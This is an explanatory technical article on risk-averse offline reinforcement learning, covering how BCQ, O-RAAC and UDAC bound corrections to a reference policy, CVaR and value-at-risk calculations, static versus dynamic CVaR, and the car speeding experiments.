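# Risk-averse perturbations of a reference policy: how they work and how far they keep an agent safe

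## Reference policies, returns and tail risk

A risk-averse perturbation of a reference policy is a design for agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The reference policy is a complete way of behaving that exists before the learning starts, usually an imitation of the people or controllers who produced the training data. The perturbation is a correction that a neural network adds to each action the reference proposes. The network is trained to improve the worst outcomes rather than the average one, and the perturbation bound Φ limits the size of the correction. The aim is to make the agent safer than its reference without straying into behaviour that nobody has observed. Whether this works depends on how much can be learned from the recorded data and on how one measures a bad outcome.

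### Policies, returns and critics

An agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for a robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent takes an action a, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and yields a reward r. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state; it may pick the same action every time or draw one at random. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

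return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Chance in the environment or the policy makes the return random, and most algorithms estimate only its average. The value Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A critic is a network that estimates this value. Many algorithms pair the critic with an actor, a network trained to choose actions with high estimated values. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, which matters when the goal includes avoiding very low returns.

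A critic learns from single steps. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give the usual recipe: take a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), compute the target

r + γQ(s′, a′),

and move Q(s, a) toward it. Here a′ is the action that the policy in training would take in s′. Part of the target is therefore itself an estimate, and researchers call this practice bootstrapping. The record contains s′, but it need not contain a′, and most of the trouble with recorded data starts there.

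### Why start from a reference

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, which can be dangerous when the agent drives a car or treats a patient. In offline learning, the designer has a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot collect more. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, such as a human driver, an older controller or a mixture of several. Designers often have no version of it that a computer can run. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) treat it as unknown and train a generative network to imitate it from the recorded states and actions. They add that a designer with access to the real behaviour policy could use it instead. The reference policy, which the agent starts from and corrects, is therefore sometimes the behaviour policy itself but more often a learned copy that contains copying errors.

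The main reason to start from the behaviour policy is that its returns are already on file, so a designer can use them to judge it. For any other policy, the designer has to estimate what would have happened. Armengol Urpí and colleagues have in mind high-stakes settings, where exploration is too risky and the only usable data come from policies that were safe enough to run.

Plain imitation would keep this advantage, but it also copies the behaviour policy's mistakes. Choosing the action the critic rates highest could fix those mistakes, but it relies on the critic's estimates for actions that nobody tried. A capped correction is a compromise between the two, which Fujimoto and colleagues adopted in their algorithm BCQ.

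### Extrapolation error

Experiments showed that the critic is less reliable than many people expected. Extrapolation error is the error in a value estimate for actions or states that the data hardly contain. Fujimoto and colleagues trace it to several related causes. The most obvious is missing data, since the estimate Q(s′, a′) can be arbitrarily bad if the record holds nothing near (s′, a′). In a random environment, a finite record also misrepresents how likely each action's outcomes are. Training also weights the critic's errors by how often a situation occurs in the record, so the critic may be accurate in situations the behaviour policy reached but inaccurate in those the new policy would reach.

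Errors like these matter because the policy favours actions with high estimated values, so the errors don't average out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising over actions picks out the action whose value the critic has overestimated, and bootstrapping then carries the error back into the estimates for earlier states. An agent that can still act in its environment can correct the error by trying the overrated action and learning from the lower-than-expected reward, but an offline agent never receives that reward.

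Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They used DDPG, a standard actor-critic method that could supposedly learn from data produced by any policy. In three experiments, they trained a DDPG agent only on recorded steps and compared it with the agent that had produced those steps.

- **Final buffer.** This experiment tested whether a large and varied dataset is enough. A behaviour agent trained for one million steps, with strong random noise (scale 0.5) on its actions, and the researchers kept every step. The offline agent then learned from the whole history.
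- **Concurrent.** This experiment removed any difference in the data. Two agents trained side by side for one million steps from one shared store of experience. Only one of them acted, with mild noise (scale 0.1).
- **Imitation.** Here the question was whether good data help. A fully trained agent served as the expert and recorded one million steps, and the offline agent learned from those.

The offline agent did significantly worse than the behaviour agent in all three cases. With the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable despite the broad coverage. With expert data, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. This is probably because an expert rarely makes mistakes, so the data contain little evidence that mistakes are bad.

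The concurrent result is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet a large gap appeared in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' different initial policies. Each agent overrates some actions at first. The acting agent tries the actions it overrates, and the results enter the shared data and correct its estimates. The passive agent overrates different actions, which the acting agent has little reason to try, so the shared data contains little that would correct the passive agent's estimates.

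That finding came from one algorithm on a few simulated robots, which is narrow evidence. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent set-up with a different algorithm on 57 Atari games, and the passive agent again generally failed to learn properly. On average, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states that came up.

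They also corrected part of the explanation. When they trained the passive agent on the acting agent's bootstrap targets, the overestimation disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. This suggests that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but isn't the root cause. The root cause is that a flexible network generalises wrongly to actions the data barely cover.

In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues made an exact copy of a trained agent, froze the original and kept training the copy on data from the original's play. The copy started with a near-optimal policy and learned from that same policy's data, yet its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. So starting from a good reference policy is not enough. Something must also keep the agent close to that policy, or the agent must learn partly from its own play. When 10 to 20% of the training data came from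 the passive agent's own play, the performance gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. This remedy isn't available in offline learning, where the agent can't collect its own data.

The remaining option is restriction, which the field has largely adopted. *SMAC* (2026) still describes value-estimation error as the main problem of offline learning, and sorts most methods into those that keep the policy's actions close to the data, those that keep unseen actions out of the critic's targets, and those that lower the values of unfamiliar actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes pulling policy improvement toward actions that the data support as a common strategy. A proof by Fujimoto and colleagues also supports restriction. It shows that in a deterministic environment, a policy that takes only recorded actions in recorded states can be evaluated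 from the data without extrapolation error. In a random environment, the same guarantee may need infinitely many samples.

### Chance and ignorance

An action can turn out badly because the environment is random or because the agent's data has gaps. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the first case with a fair coin flip, which nobody can predict however much they know about the coin. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it, so this uncertainty is epistemic. A driving agent faces aleatoric uncertainty on a road that is icy one day in twenty, and epistemic uncertainty on a road that no driver in its data ever took.

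Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, built a one-step problem with both aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the outcome) and epistemic uncertainty (what the data leave unsettled). The action is a single number, and an ensemble of networks, each trained to predict the outcome, represents the epistemic uncertainty. An agent that maximises the average prediction picks a = 1, which lies outside the data. Among the actions in the data, a = 0.4 has the best average, but its outcomes vary a lot. An agent that considers only the worst tenth of predicted outcomes prefers a = −0.35 to a = 0.4, and it also avoids the region without data, because the networks disagree there. When everything is Gaussian, the variance of the predicted outcome is proportional to σ_A² + σ_E², the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances, so aversion to spread penalises both.

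That approach merges the two kinds of uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues point out that earlier risk-averse offline methods dealt with them separately. The method of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, for example, uses a risk-averse objective to handle randomness in outcomes and stays close to an imitation of the behaviour policy to handle lack of data. The distinction matters because a distributional critic trained on a fixed dataset can make confident but wrong predictions about actions missing from it.

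Ignorance can persist however much data is collected if the behaviour policy systematically avoids something. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of an operator who decides when to replace a machine that wears out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long log contains almost nothing about running a badly worn machine.

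*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a hidden bit determines the outcome at one input, and all the training data come from a second input, where outcomes are coin flips unrelated to the bit. No amount of this data reduces the uncertainty about the bit, but a single observation at the first input removes it. If a small fraction η of the data comes from the first input, the number of samples needed to learn the bit grows like 1/η.

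Young also proves that disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can fail as a warning sign. Depending on how the networks are trained, it may shrink to zero while real ignorance remains, or reflect little more than their random starting values. Agents that rely on disagreement alone to stay near the data therefore warrant some caution. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contains contradictions. This section needs only a rougher distinction between bad luck that appears in the record and bad luck that cannot appear there.

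### Value at risk and CVaR

An agent's objective can fail to reflect bad luck even when the record shows it. For example, suppose a vehicle chooses one speed a for a whole trip and earns a return of 100a. If a exceeds 1, it also faces a 0.05 probability of a 300 penalty. This simplifies a task from Armengol Urpí and colleagues, in which a simulated car races to a goal and risks a random fine at every step above the speed limit.

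At a = 1.0 the return is always 100. At a = 1.2 it is 120 on most trips and 120 − 300 = −180 on one trip in twenty. The mean at the higher speed is

0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × (−180) = 114 − 9 = 105.

The choice a = 1.2 has the better mean return. The penalty is large, but its weight in the average is 0.05, so it lowers the mean by 15 points, while the extra speed adds 20. Any disaster can be outweighed in this way if it is rare enough relative to its size. The vast majority of offline research nonetheless optimises the mean, according to Rigter and colleagues.

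Tail risk is about how bad the worst small fraction α of returns is. An old measure of it, from finance, is value at risk (VaR). *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it, for returns where higher is better, as the smallest number z such that the return is at or below z with probability at least α. With α = 0.1 and a = 1.2, the probability of a return at or below −180 is 0.05, which is less than 0.1, so the value at risk is 120. That is higher than the mean, and it would still be 120 if the penalty were 3,000. This is because value at risk gives the smallest loss among the worst cases and doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond that threshold are, as Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) makes the same criticism for learning agents.

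Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst cases instead. Write q(u) for the u-quantile of the return Z, the smallest z for which Z is at or below z with probability at least u. Then

α-CVaR(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du.

In words, line up the possible returns from worst to best and average the first fraction α of them. At a = 1.2 the quantile is −180 for u up to 0.05 and 120 after that, so the worst tenth is half disaster and half ordinary trip:

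0.1-CVaR = (0.05 × (−180) + 0.05 × 120) / 0.1 = (−9 + 6) / 0.1 = −30.

At a = 1.0 every quantile is 100, so the 0.1-CVaR is also 100. The faster speed has a higher mean (105 versus 100) but a lower 0.1-CVaR (−30 versus 100).

A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. For continuous distributions that is correct. Here it would be badly wrong, because every possible return is at or below 120, and the shortcut gives back the mean of 105. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a version that takes only as much of the lump at 120 as the worst tenth has room for:

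(1/0.1) × (105 + 120 × (0.1 − 1)) = 10 × (105 − 108) = −30.

"Expected shortfall" and CVaR are two names for the same quantity. Much of the finance literature uses it to measure losses as positive numbers, so lower values are better.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* also describes CVaR as the lowest average return an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the total stays 1. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of the penalty from 0.05 to 0.5, and the mean is again 0.5 × (−180) + 0.5 × 120 = −30. A smaller α means more pessimism, and at α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary mean. For any α of at least 0.05, the CVaR at a = 1.2 is 120 − 15/α. This is below 100 when α is less than 0.75, so even a fairly mildly risk-averse agent prefers the slower speed.

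When a task has many steps, one can apply CVaR once to the total return of the episode, or at every step to what may come next. Rigter and colleagues use the stepwise version. They note that the episode version can be inconsistent over time, meaning that an action that looks less risky now may not look less risky later, and that its best policy may have to depend on the past as well as the current state.

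These calculations assume that the odds are known, but an offline agent has to estimate them from the record. If the record holds twenty independent trips at a = 1.2, the chance that none of them incurred the penalty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and in that case the estimated 0.1-CVaR is 120. If the behaviour policy never drove faster than 1, the record contains no penalties, however long it is. A critic that has learned the pattern 100a from the slower trips could well extend it to a = 1.2 and predict a return of 120 with no bad tail.

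## How a bounded risk-averse perturbation works

The bound Φ on the perturbation keeps the agent close to speeds people have driven, so that a critic's mistake about an untried speed does less harm. BCQ introduced the bounded perturbation in 2019 to improve the average return. In 2021, O-RAAC kept the bound but trained the perturbation to improve the worst outcomes instead.

### BCQ

In each state, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) uses a generative model, a network trained to produce actions like those in the record, to propose n candidate actions. A second network, ξ, shifts each candidate by at most Φ in either direction. The critic then estimates the value of each shifted candidate, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate.

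Fujimoto and colleagues added the shift because the generative model may rarely produce the best action near the data, and sampling until it turns up could take a prohibitive number of draws. The shift lets the agent search the neighbourhood of each candidate instead. They train the network ξ by following the slope of the critic to raise the estimated value of the shifted action.

BCQ also makes its value estimates more cautious. It trains two critics from different random starting values and uses a weighted average of their estimates in the training target, with more weight on the lower one. For example, with a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, estimates of 100 and 140 give 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 110, while a plain average would give 120. The two estimates tend to differ where data are sparse, so the weighting lowers the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

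Both n and Φ control how far BCQ departs from the data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is plain imitation. As n grows without limit and Φ approaches the full width of the action range, it becomes ordinary Q-learning, which takes the action the critic rates highest. Setting Φ to 0 isn't enough to give imitation, because with many candidates the agent can still favour actions that the generative model rarely proposes.

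### The parts of O-RAAC

O-RAAC, the offline risk-averse actor-critic of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, computes its action as

a = b + Φ·ξ(s, b),

where b is a random draw from the reference policy in state s. The last layer of ξ is a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so no component of the action can move by more than Φ. The policy draws a single b and has no step in which the critic chooses among candidates, so ξ has to supply all the improvement. Since ξ receives b as well as s, it can correct different proposals in different ways.

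Combining a random b with a deterministic correction is a compromise. A risk-averse agent should avoid extra randomness in its actions because it spreads out the returns, but a random policy is less likely to overfit a fixed dataset. In O-RAAC, all the policy's randomness comes from the imitation.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) supplies b. Its encoder E takes a recorded state and action and outputs the mean μ and covariance Σ of a Gaussian distribution. A code z drawn from that Gaussian goes to the decoder D, which tries to rebuild the action from s and z. Training minimises

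(a − D(s, z))² + ½ KL(N(μ, Σ), N(0, I)).

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the KL term keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian. After training, the agent can therefore draw z from the standard Gaussian, without any recorded action, and decode it into a plausible action for a new state. Different codes give different actions, so the VAE can reproduce several habits in the same state. Armengol Urpí and colleagues chose it over simpler imitation to avoid mode collapse, in which a model reproduces only some of the habits in the data. The VAE copies reckless and careful drivers alike, so any extra caution has to come from ξ.

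### Training the critic on quantiles

The distributional critic is a network Z(s, a; τ) that takes a quantile level τ between 0 and 1 and outputs the estimated τ-quantile of the return. For a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm draws two levels τ and τ′ at random, takes the current policy's action a′ in s′, and computes the error

δ = r + γZ′(s′, a′; τ′) − Z(s, a; τ).

Here Z′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from jumping at every training step. The loss for this error is

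L(δ; τ) = |τ − 1{δ < 0}| × H(δ),

where 1{δ < 0} equals 1 if δ is negative and 0 otherwise. H is the Huber function: δ²/(2κ) when |δ| is at most a threshold κ, and |δ| − κ/2 beyond it. It grows only linearly for large errors, so a few extreme steps don't dominate the training.

The weight in front of H turns the prediction into a quantile. The weight is 1 − τ when the prediction is too high, which makes δ negative, and τ when the prediction is too low. At a low level such as τ = 0.03, the loss therefore penalizes predicting too much far more than predicting too little.

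Consider the vehicle from the earlier speed example. At speed 1.2 it returns −180 on one trip in twenty and 120 on the others. Ignoring the rounding of H near zero, the average loss at τ = 0.03 is

- 0.97 × 300 × 0.05 = 14.55 for a prediction of 120, and
- 0.03 × 300 × 0.95 = 8.55 for a prediction of −180.

Training therefore moves the 0.03-quantile to −180, which is correct. At τ = 0.1 the same sums are 13.5 and 28.5, so training moves the prediction to 120, which is also correct. O-RAAC averages the loss over 32 draws of τ paired with 32 draws of τ′, so one network learns the whole distribution.

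The action a′ in the target already includes the correction, so the critic learns partly from its own estimates for actions that may differ from the imitated ones by as much as Φ. A small Φ keeps these actions close to the imitated ones but doesn't ensure that the data contain them.

### Training the correction on the tail

The quantile form makes CVaR cheap to compute. The α-CVaR is the average of the quantiles between 0 and α, so it is enough to draw K levels uniformly from that range and average the critic's outputs:

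CVaR ≈ (1/K) Σ Z(s, b + Φ·ξ(s, b); τₖ), with each τₖ drawn from U(0, α).

The actor loss is minus this quantity, averaged over recorded states. Armengol Urpí and colleagues use α = 0.1 and K = 8. An estimate from eight draws is noisy. At speed 1.2, each draw gives −180 or 120 with equal chance, so the average of eight has the correct mean of −30 but a standard deviation of about 53. Averaging over a batch of states reduces this noise. Drawing the levels from the whole range between 0 and 1 would make the actor maximise the mean instead, and other ways of drawing them give other attitudes to risk.

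One pass of the training loop goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps (s, a, r, s′).
2. Sample a proposal in s′ from the VAE, add the current correction to get a′, and compute δ for every pair of levels τ and τ′.
3. Encode and decode the recorded action in s to get b, and compute the corrected action b + Φ·ξ(s, b).
4. Compute the quantile loss for the critic, the CVaR loss for ξ and the reconstruction loss for the VAE.
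5. Take one gradient step on each network, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the critic and the VAE and 0.0001 for ξ.
6. Move the slow copies of the critic and ξ 0.5% of the way toward the current networks.

In the published pseudocode, ξ learns to correct the VAE's reconstructions of recorded actions. The finished agent uses only the decoder and ξ, and ξ then corrects actions decoded from fresh random codes. How closely these actions match the reconstructions depends on how well the VAE has learned the data.

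### UDAC's diffusion model

A VAE can struggle with data from many sources of mixed quality. In *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced UDAC, which replaces the VAE with a diffusion model but keeps the formula for the corrected action, the quantile critic and the CVaR loss. The work appeared at the robotics conference IROS as *Diffusion policies for risk-averse behavior modeling in offline reinforcement learning* (2025).

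A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the algorithm mixes a recorded action with a random amount of Gaussian noise and trains a network to predict the noise from the mixture, the state and the noise level. To propose an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of N steps. Each proposal takes N passes through the network, so Chen and colleagues keep N small.

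They also add a classifier to steer the proposals. At each denoising step, the half-finished action moves in the direction

∇ log p(aⁱ⁻¹ | aⁱ) + ∇ log p(s | aⁱ⁻¹).

The first gradient comes from the diffusion model. The second comes from the classifier and pulls the action toward ones that fit the current state. Chen and colleagues intend this to clean up the poor trajectories in mixed data. However, the classifier term as they write it contains no reward, so it is hard to see how it could distinguish a good recorded action from a bad one that is equally typical of the state. The diffusion model itself seems to help, since the 0.1-CVaR fell on all three simulated robots when they switched back to a VAE. In either version, ξ and its bound work as they do in O-RAAC.

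### What the bound allows

At Φ = 0, O-RAAC follows its imitation policy unchanged, with all the risks of the recorded behaviour. A large Φ lets the correction override the proposal, and the agent then depends on the critic's estimates for actions far from the data. If each action component runs from −1 to 1, Φ = 2 is enough to reach any action from any proposal. Armengol Urpí and colleagues found that values between 0.05 and 0.5 worked best, depending on the task.

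A lower Φ is not necessarily safer, as the speed example shows. Suppose the reference always proposes 1.2 and the critic is perfectly accurate. At any speed a above 1, the mean is 100a − 15 and the 0.1-CVaR is 100a − 150, since half of the worst tenth of trips incur the 300 penalty. At or below 1, both are 100a.

| Φ | Allowed speeds | Speed with the best 0.1-CVaR | Its 0.1-CVaR | Speed with the best mean | Its 0.1-CVaR |
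|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −30 | 1.2 | −30 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.3 | −20 | 1.3 | −20 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 to 1.45 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.45 | −5 |

With Φ = 0.25, the agent that maximises CVaR slows to 1.0 and avoids the penalty, while the agent that maximises the mean speeds up to 1.45. With Φ = 0.1, both agents choose 1.3, so even the risk-averse agent drives faster than the reference it was meant to make safer. No allowed speed now avoids the penalty, and the penalty's probability and size are the same at every allowed speed. The risk-averse agent can therefore improve its worst tenth of trips only by earning more on them, which it does by driving faster.

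A tighter bound is therefore not always safer. The bound has to be wide enough for the correction to reach a safe action, which here means at least 0.2. With Φ = 0.1, the correction goes in the wrong direction because the full penalty applies as soon as speed exceeds 1. If the penalty instead rose by more than 200 for each extra unit of speed, the CVaR would fall as speed rose above 1, and the agent would slow to 1.1, though it would still risk the penalty.

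The same fixed bound can also work for one proposal and fail for another. With Φ = 0.25, the agent slows down when the reference is only a little too fast. But if the reference proposes a higher speed of 1.3, the allowed speeds run from 1.05 to 1.55, and the agent speeds up to 1.55.

With a very wide bound (Φ above 1.3), the agent would go as fast as it could, even with a perfect critic. Above a speed of 2.5, the ordinary return is high enough that the 0.1-CVaR exceeds 100 despite the penalty. CVaR weights bad outcomes heavily, but other gains can still offset them.

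These choices also assume that the agent compares every allowed speed. O-RAAC instead follows the critic's gradient, and at 1.2 the true CVaR rises with speed. Gradient training could therefore push the agent up to 1.45 even with an accurate critic, although 1.0 is within reach. BCQ compares candidates directly, so it could still choose a safe speed if one of its candidates was safe. The car task of Armengol Urpí and colleagues is easier for gradient training. Its fines come step by step, so slowing down a little can avoid some of them, and their agent without the imitation part did learn to stay below the limit.

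### Noise, adversaries and mixtures

Several other techniques that change an agent's actions or combine policies are easy to confuse with this one. The most common is exploration noise, which Fujimoto and colleagues used to collect varied data on Hopper and switched off to evaluate the agent. Such noise has no preferred direction and no hard limit, whereas the correction ξ is a learned function with a fixed cap and stays on when the agent is in use.

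An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to make the agent do worse, either to test it or to make it more robust. The correction in O-RAAC is meant to make the agent do better. The mathematics of CVaR also involves an imagined adversary, but it changes the probabilities, not the actions. How much it can change them depends on α, and how much the agent can adjust its actions in response depends on Φ.

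A mixture comes closer to the design. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, combine a risk-neutral policy πⁿ with an adjustable policy π′:

π(a | s) = w(s)π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s))πⁿ(a | s).

The weight w(s) lies between 0 and 1 and is learned for each state. This formula blends probabilities, whereas O-RAAC adds a number to the action. If w(s) = 0.1, the agent usually acts exactly as πⁿ would, but one time in ten it follows π′, whose action may be completely different. A bounded correction can change every action, but only by a small amount.

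Luo and colleagues use a small maze to show where a mixture is useful. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 10. The shortest path crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30, and a longer path avoids it. The cautious agent needs to depart from the risk-neutral policy only at the start. Once it has turned toward the longer path, the risk-neutral policy also follows that path. In their trained agent, w was high only around the starting cell. A small shift could not replace the mixture here, because turning a different way in a maze is not a small change.

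Luo and colleagues' method also learns from new episodes, while O-RAAC uses only recorded data. The usual way to improve CVaR from new episodes discards all but the worst fraction α of them, and it gets no signal when those worst episodes have equal returns. The risk-neutral part of the mixture can learn from every episode, and it moves the agent past the point where the signal disappears. Luo and colleagues found that training the risk-neutral network beforehand often led to a poor final policy in their harder tasks, so in those tasks they trained it alongside the rest. Their starting point therefore changes during training, and their method doesn't limit how far the agent can move from it.

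### CVaR from each state and CVaR of the episode

O-RAAC trains its actor to maximise the CVaR of the return from each recorded state onward, but Armengol Urpí and colleagues state their goal as the risk of the total return and test agents by the 0.1-CVaR of whole episodes. Researchers distinguish the following objectives.

- **Static CVaR** is the episode version, applied once to the total return.
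- **Dynamic CVaR** is the stepwise version, given by the recursion D(s, a) = CVaR[r + γD(s′, π(s′))].
- **State-by-state CVaR** looks at the full distribution of returns from the current state and picks the action with the best CVaR. O-RAAC and UDAC train their actors this way.

Their car task shows how far apart the static and dynamic measures can be. A car above the speed limit risks a fine of 25 with probability 0.2 at each step, and a car at full power spends 13 steps above the limit. If we ignore discounting and count only the fines, the car gets an average of about 5.4 fines in the worst tenth of runs, so the static measure gives a loss of about 134. The dynamic measure is computed from the worst tenth of outcomes at every step. Because a fine has probability 0.2, those outcomes are always fines, and the loss comes to 13 × 25 = 325, even though the chance of 13 fines in a row is less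 than one in a billion.

At the first risky step, the state-by-state measure agrees with the static measure, which covers the whole episode. At the last risky step, only one possible fine remains, and the state-by-state measure counts it in full, as 25. Under the static measure, the thirteenth risky step adds only about 10 to the loss, because bad luck on every step is rare. An agent trained state by state may therefore be more cautious late in the episode than the static measure warrants.

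The mismatch can also make an agent choose badly. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that the state-by-state rule need not reach either the static or the dynamic optimum. In one of their counterexamples, with numbers added for illustration, an agent has a 0.8 probability of earning 100, which ends the episode. Otherwise it earns nothing yet and can either accept a certain 5 or try again, with the same 0.8 probability of earning 100 and a 0.2 probability of earning nothing.

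After a first failure, trying again has a 0.1-CVaR of 0, since the worst tenth of outcomes all pay nothing. The state-by-state rule therefore accepts the 5. Seen from the start, this is a poor plan. One episode in five ends with 5, so the episode's 0.1-CVaR is 5. If the agent always tries again, only 4% of episodes pay nothing, and the worst tenth averages

(0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 100) / 0.1 = 60.

The mean is also higher, at 96 against 81. The rule gives up both average return and safety, as the episode measures it.

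An agent using dynamic CVaR would also accept the 5 here, but another of their examples separates dynamic CVaR from the state-by-state rule. In that example, the agent must choose at the start between a certain 5 and the same gamble with the second attempt built in. Under the state-by-state rule, the agent takes the gamble because its 0.1-CVaR is 60. Under dynamic CVaR, the position after a first failure has a value of 0, and so does the whole gamble, because a first failure is likelier than one in ten. The agent therefore takes the 5. The state-by-state rule, which O-RAAC follows, thus leads to the same choice as dynamic CVaR in the first problem and static CVaR in the second.

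Lim and Malik studied agents that choose among a finite set of actions, but Luo and colleagues extend the objection to actor-critic methods that, like O-RAAC, train the actor on the critic's CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) likewise warns that applying a fixed risk measure at every step does not necessarily optimise either kind of risk over a whole trajectory.

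The objectives coincide when an agent makes a single decision from a fixed proposal, as in the speed example. They can differ when random outcomes accumulate over several steps or affect which states the agent reaches, or when the proposal itself is random. Suppose the reference proposes 1.2 on half the trips and 1.3 on the other half, and the corrections with Φ = 0.25 turn these into 1.0 and 1.55. The CVaRs at the two speeds are 100 and 5, and the actor loss uses their average, 52.5. The worst tenth of all trips averages only 38.75, because it contains every penalty from the faster half.

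Armengol Urpí and colleagues justify using policies that depend only on the current state by citing a 2010 theorem by Andrzej Ruszczyński, which they take to show that such policies include the optimal one for many common risk measures. As Lim and Malik describe it, the theorem concerns recursive dynamic risk measures. It doesn't cover the CVaR of the total return, which is the measure used in O-RAAC's stated goal and tests. For that measure, *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites several proofs that policies limited to the current state can be suboptimal.

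The missing information is how well the episode has gone so far. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show that a single extra number can carry it. They work with costs, but the idea is the same for returns, where

CVaR(Z) = max over k of { k − (1/α) E[max(k − Z, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold k, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below k. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to (k − r)/γ, the amount it still needs to earn. In the example with two attempts and no discounting, the best k is 100. After a first failure, the agent still needs 100. Accepting the 5 leaves a shortfall of 95, while trying again leaves an expected shortfall of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the agent tries again. The formula then gives the correct value, 100 − (0.2 × 20)/0.1 = 60.

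This remedy needs more data, since an agent may need to see the same situation under many thresholds. Lim and Malik reduce the amount needed by learning one return distribution for each state and action and tracking the threshold only when choosing actions. They prove that, given the correct distributions, this method recovers the optimal policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state. It is an open question whether training always converges to those distributions. A bounded perturbation could also track the threshold if ξ took it as an extra input, but neither O-RAAC nor UDAC does this.

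Static CVaR also has flaws as a measure of safety. Bäuerle and Ott give an example in which an agent can take a needless loss on a lucky branch without worsening its CVaR, because the unlucky branch already makes up the whole tail. An agent that has earned a lot of reward early on may also take larger risks later without worsening its CVaR. A designer who wants caution at every moment may welcome the extra caution of the state-by-state rule. Still, O-RAAC's good episode scores are experimental results that its training objective does not imply.

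## Experiments on return and tail risk

Armengol Urpí and colleagues scored O-RAAC by its average episode return and its 0.1-CVaR. In their first task, the agent gathers its own experience without a reference policy, which isolates the effect of the risk-averse objective.

### The car task

In the speeding task mentioned earlier, a car starts at rest and has to reach a goal 2.5 units away. At each step the agent picks an acceleration between −1 and 1. The agent loses 10 points per step, earns 370 for reaching the goal, and has a 0.2 probability of a 25-point penalty at each step above a speed of 1. Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained three agents, RAAC, D4PG and WCPG, with five random seeds each. RAAC is O-RAAC without the imitation policy. D4PG maximises the mean return. WCPG aims to maximise the 0.1-CVaR, but it assumes that returns are Gaussian and so learns only their mean and variance.

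| Agent | 0.1-CVaR | Mean | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG | 15.8 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |

D4PG and WCPG both accelerate as hard as they can. RAAC levels off below the speed limit and never risks a fine, so its return has no random part and its tail return equals its mean return. Compared with D4PG, RAAC's return is about 32 points higher in the tail and about 32 points lower on average.

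Most of that loss arose because RAAC hadn't learned to drive as fast as the speed limit allows. The fast car's scores fit a run with 23 charges of 10 points and 12 chances of a fine, one fewer of each than the step counts suggest: 370 − 230 − 12 × 5 = 80. Counted the same way, a car that accelerates to a speed of exactly 1 and holds it reaches the goal in 30 moves and scores 70. Obeying the limit should therefore lower the mean return by only about 10 points, and RAAC lost the other 22 by driving more slowly than it had to.

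Armengol Urpí and colleagues blame WCPG's failure on its Gaussian assumption. The car spends at most 13 steps above the limit, too few for the total of its fines to be close to Gaussian. They add that WCPG underestimates the variance of fast driving and therefore overestimates its CVaR.

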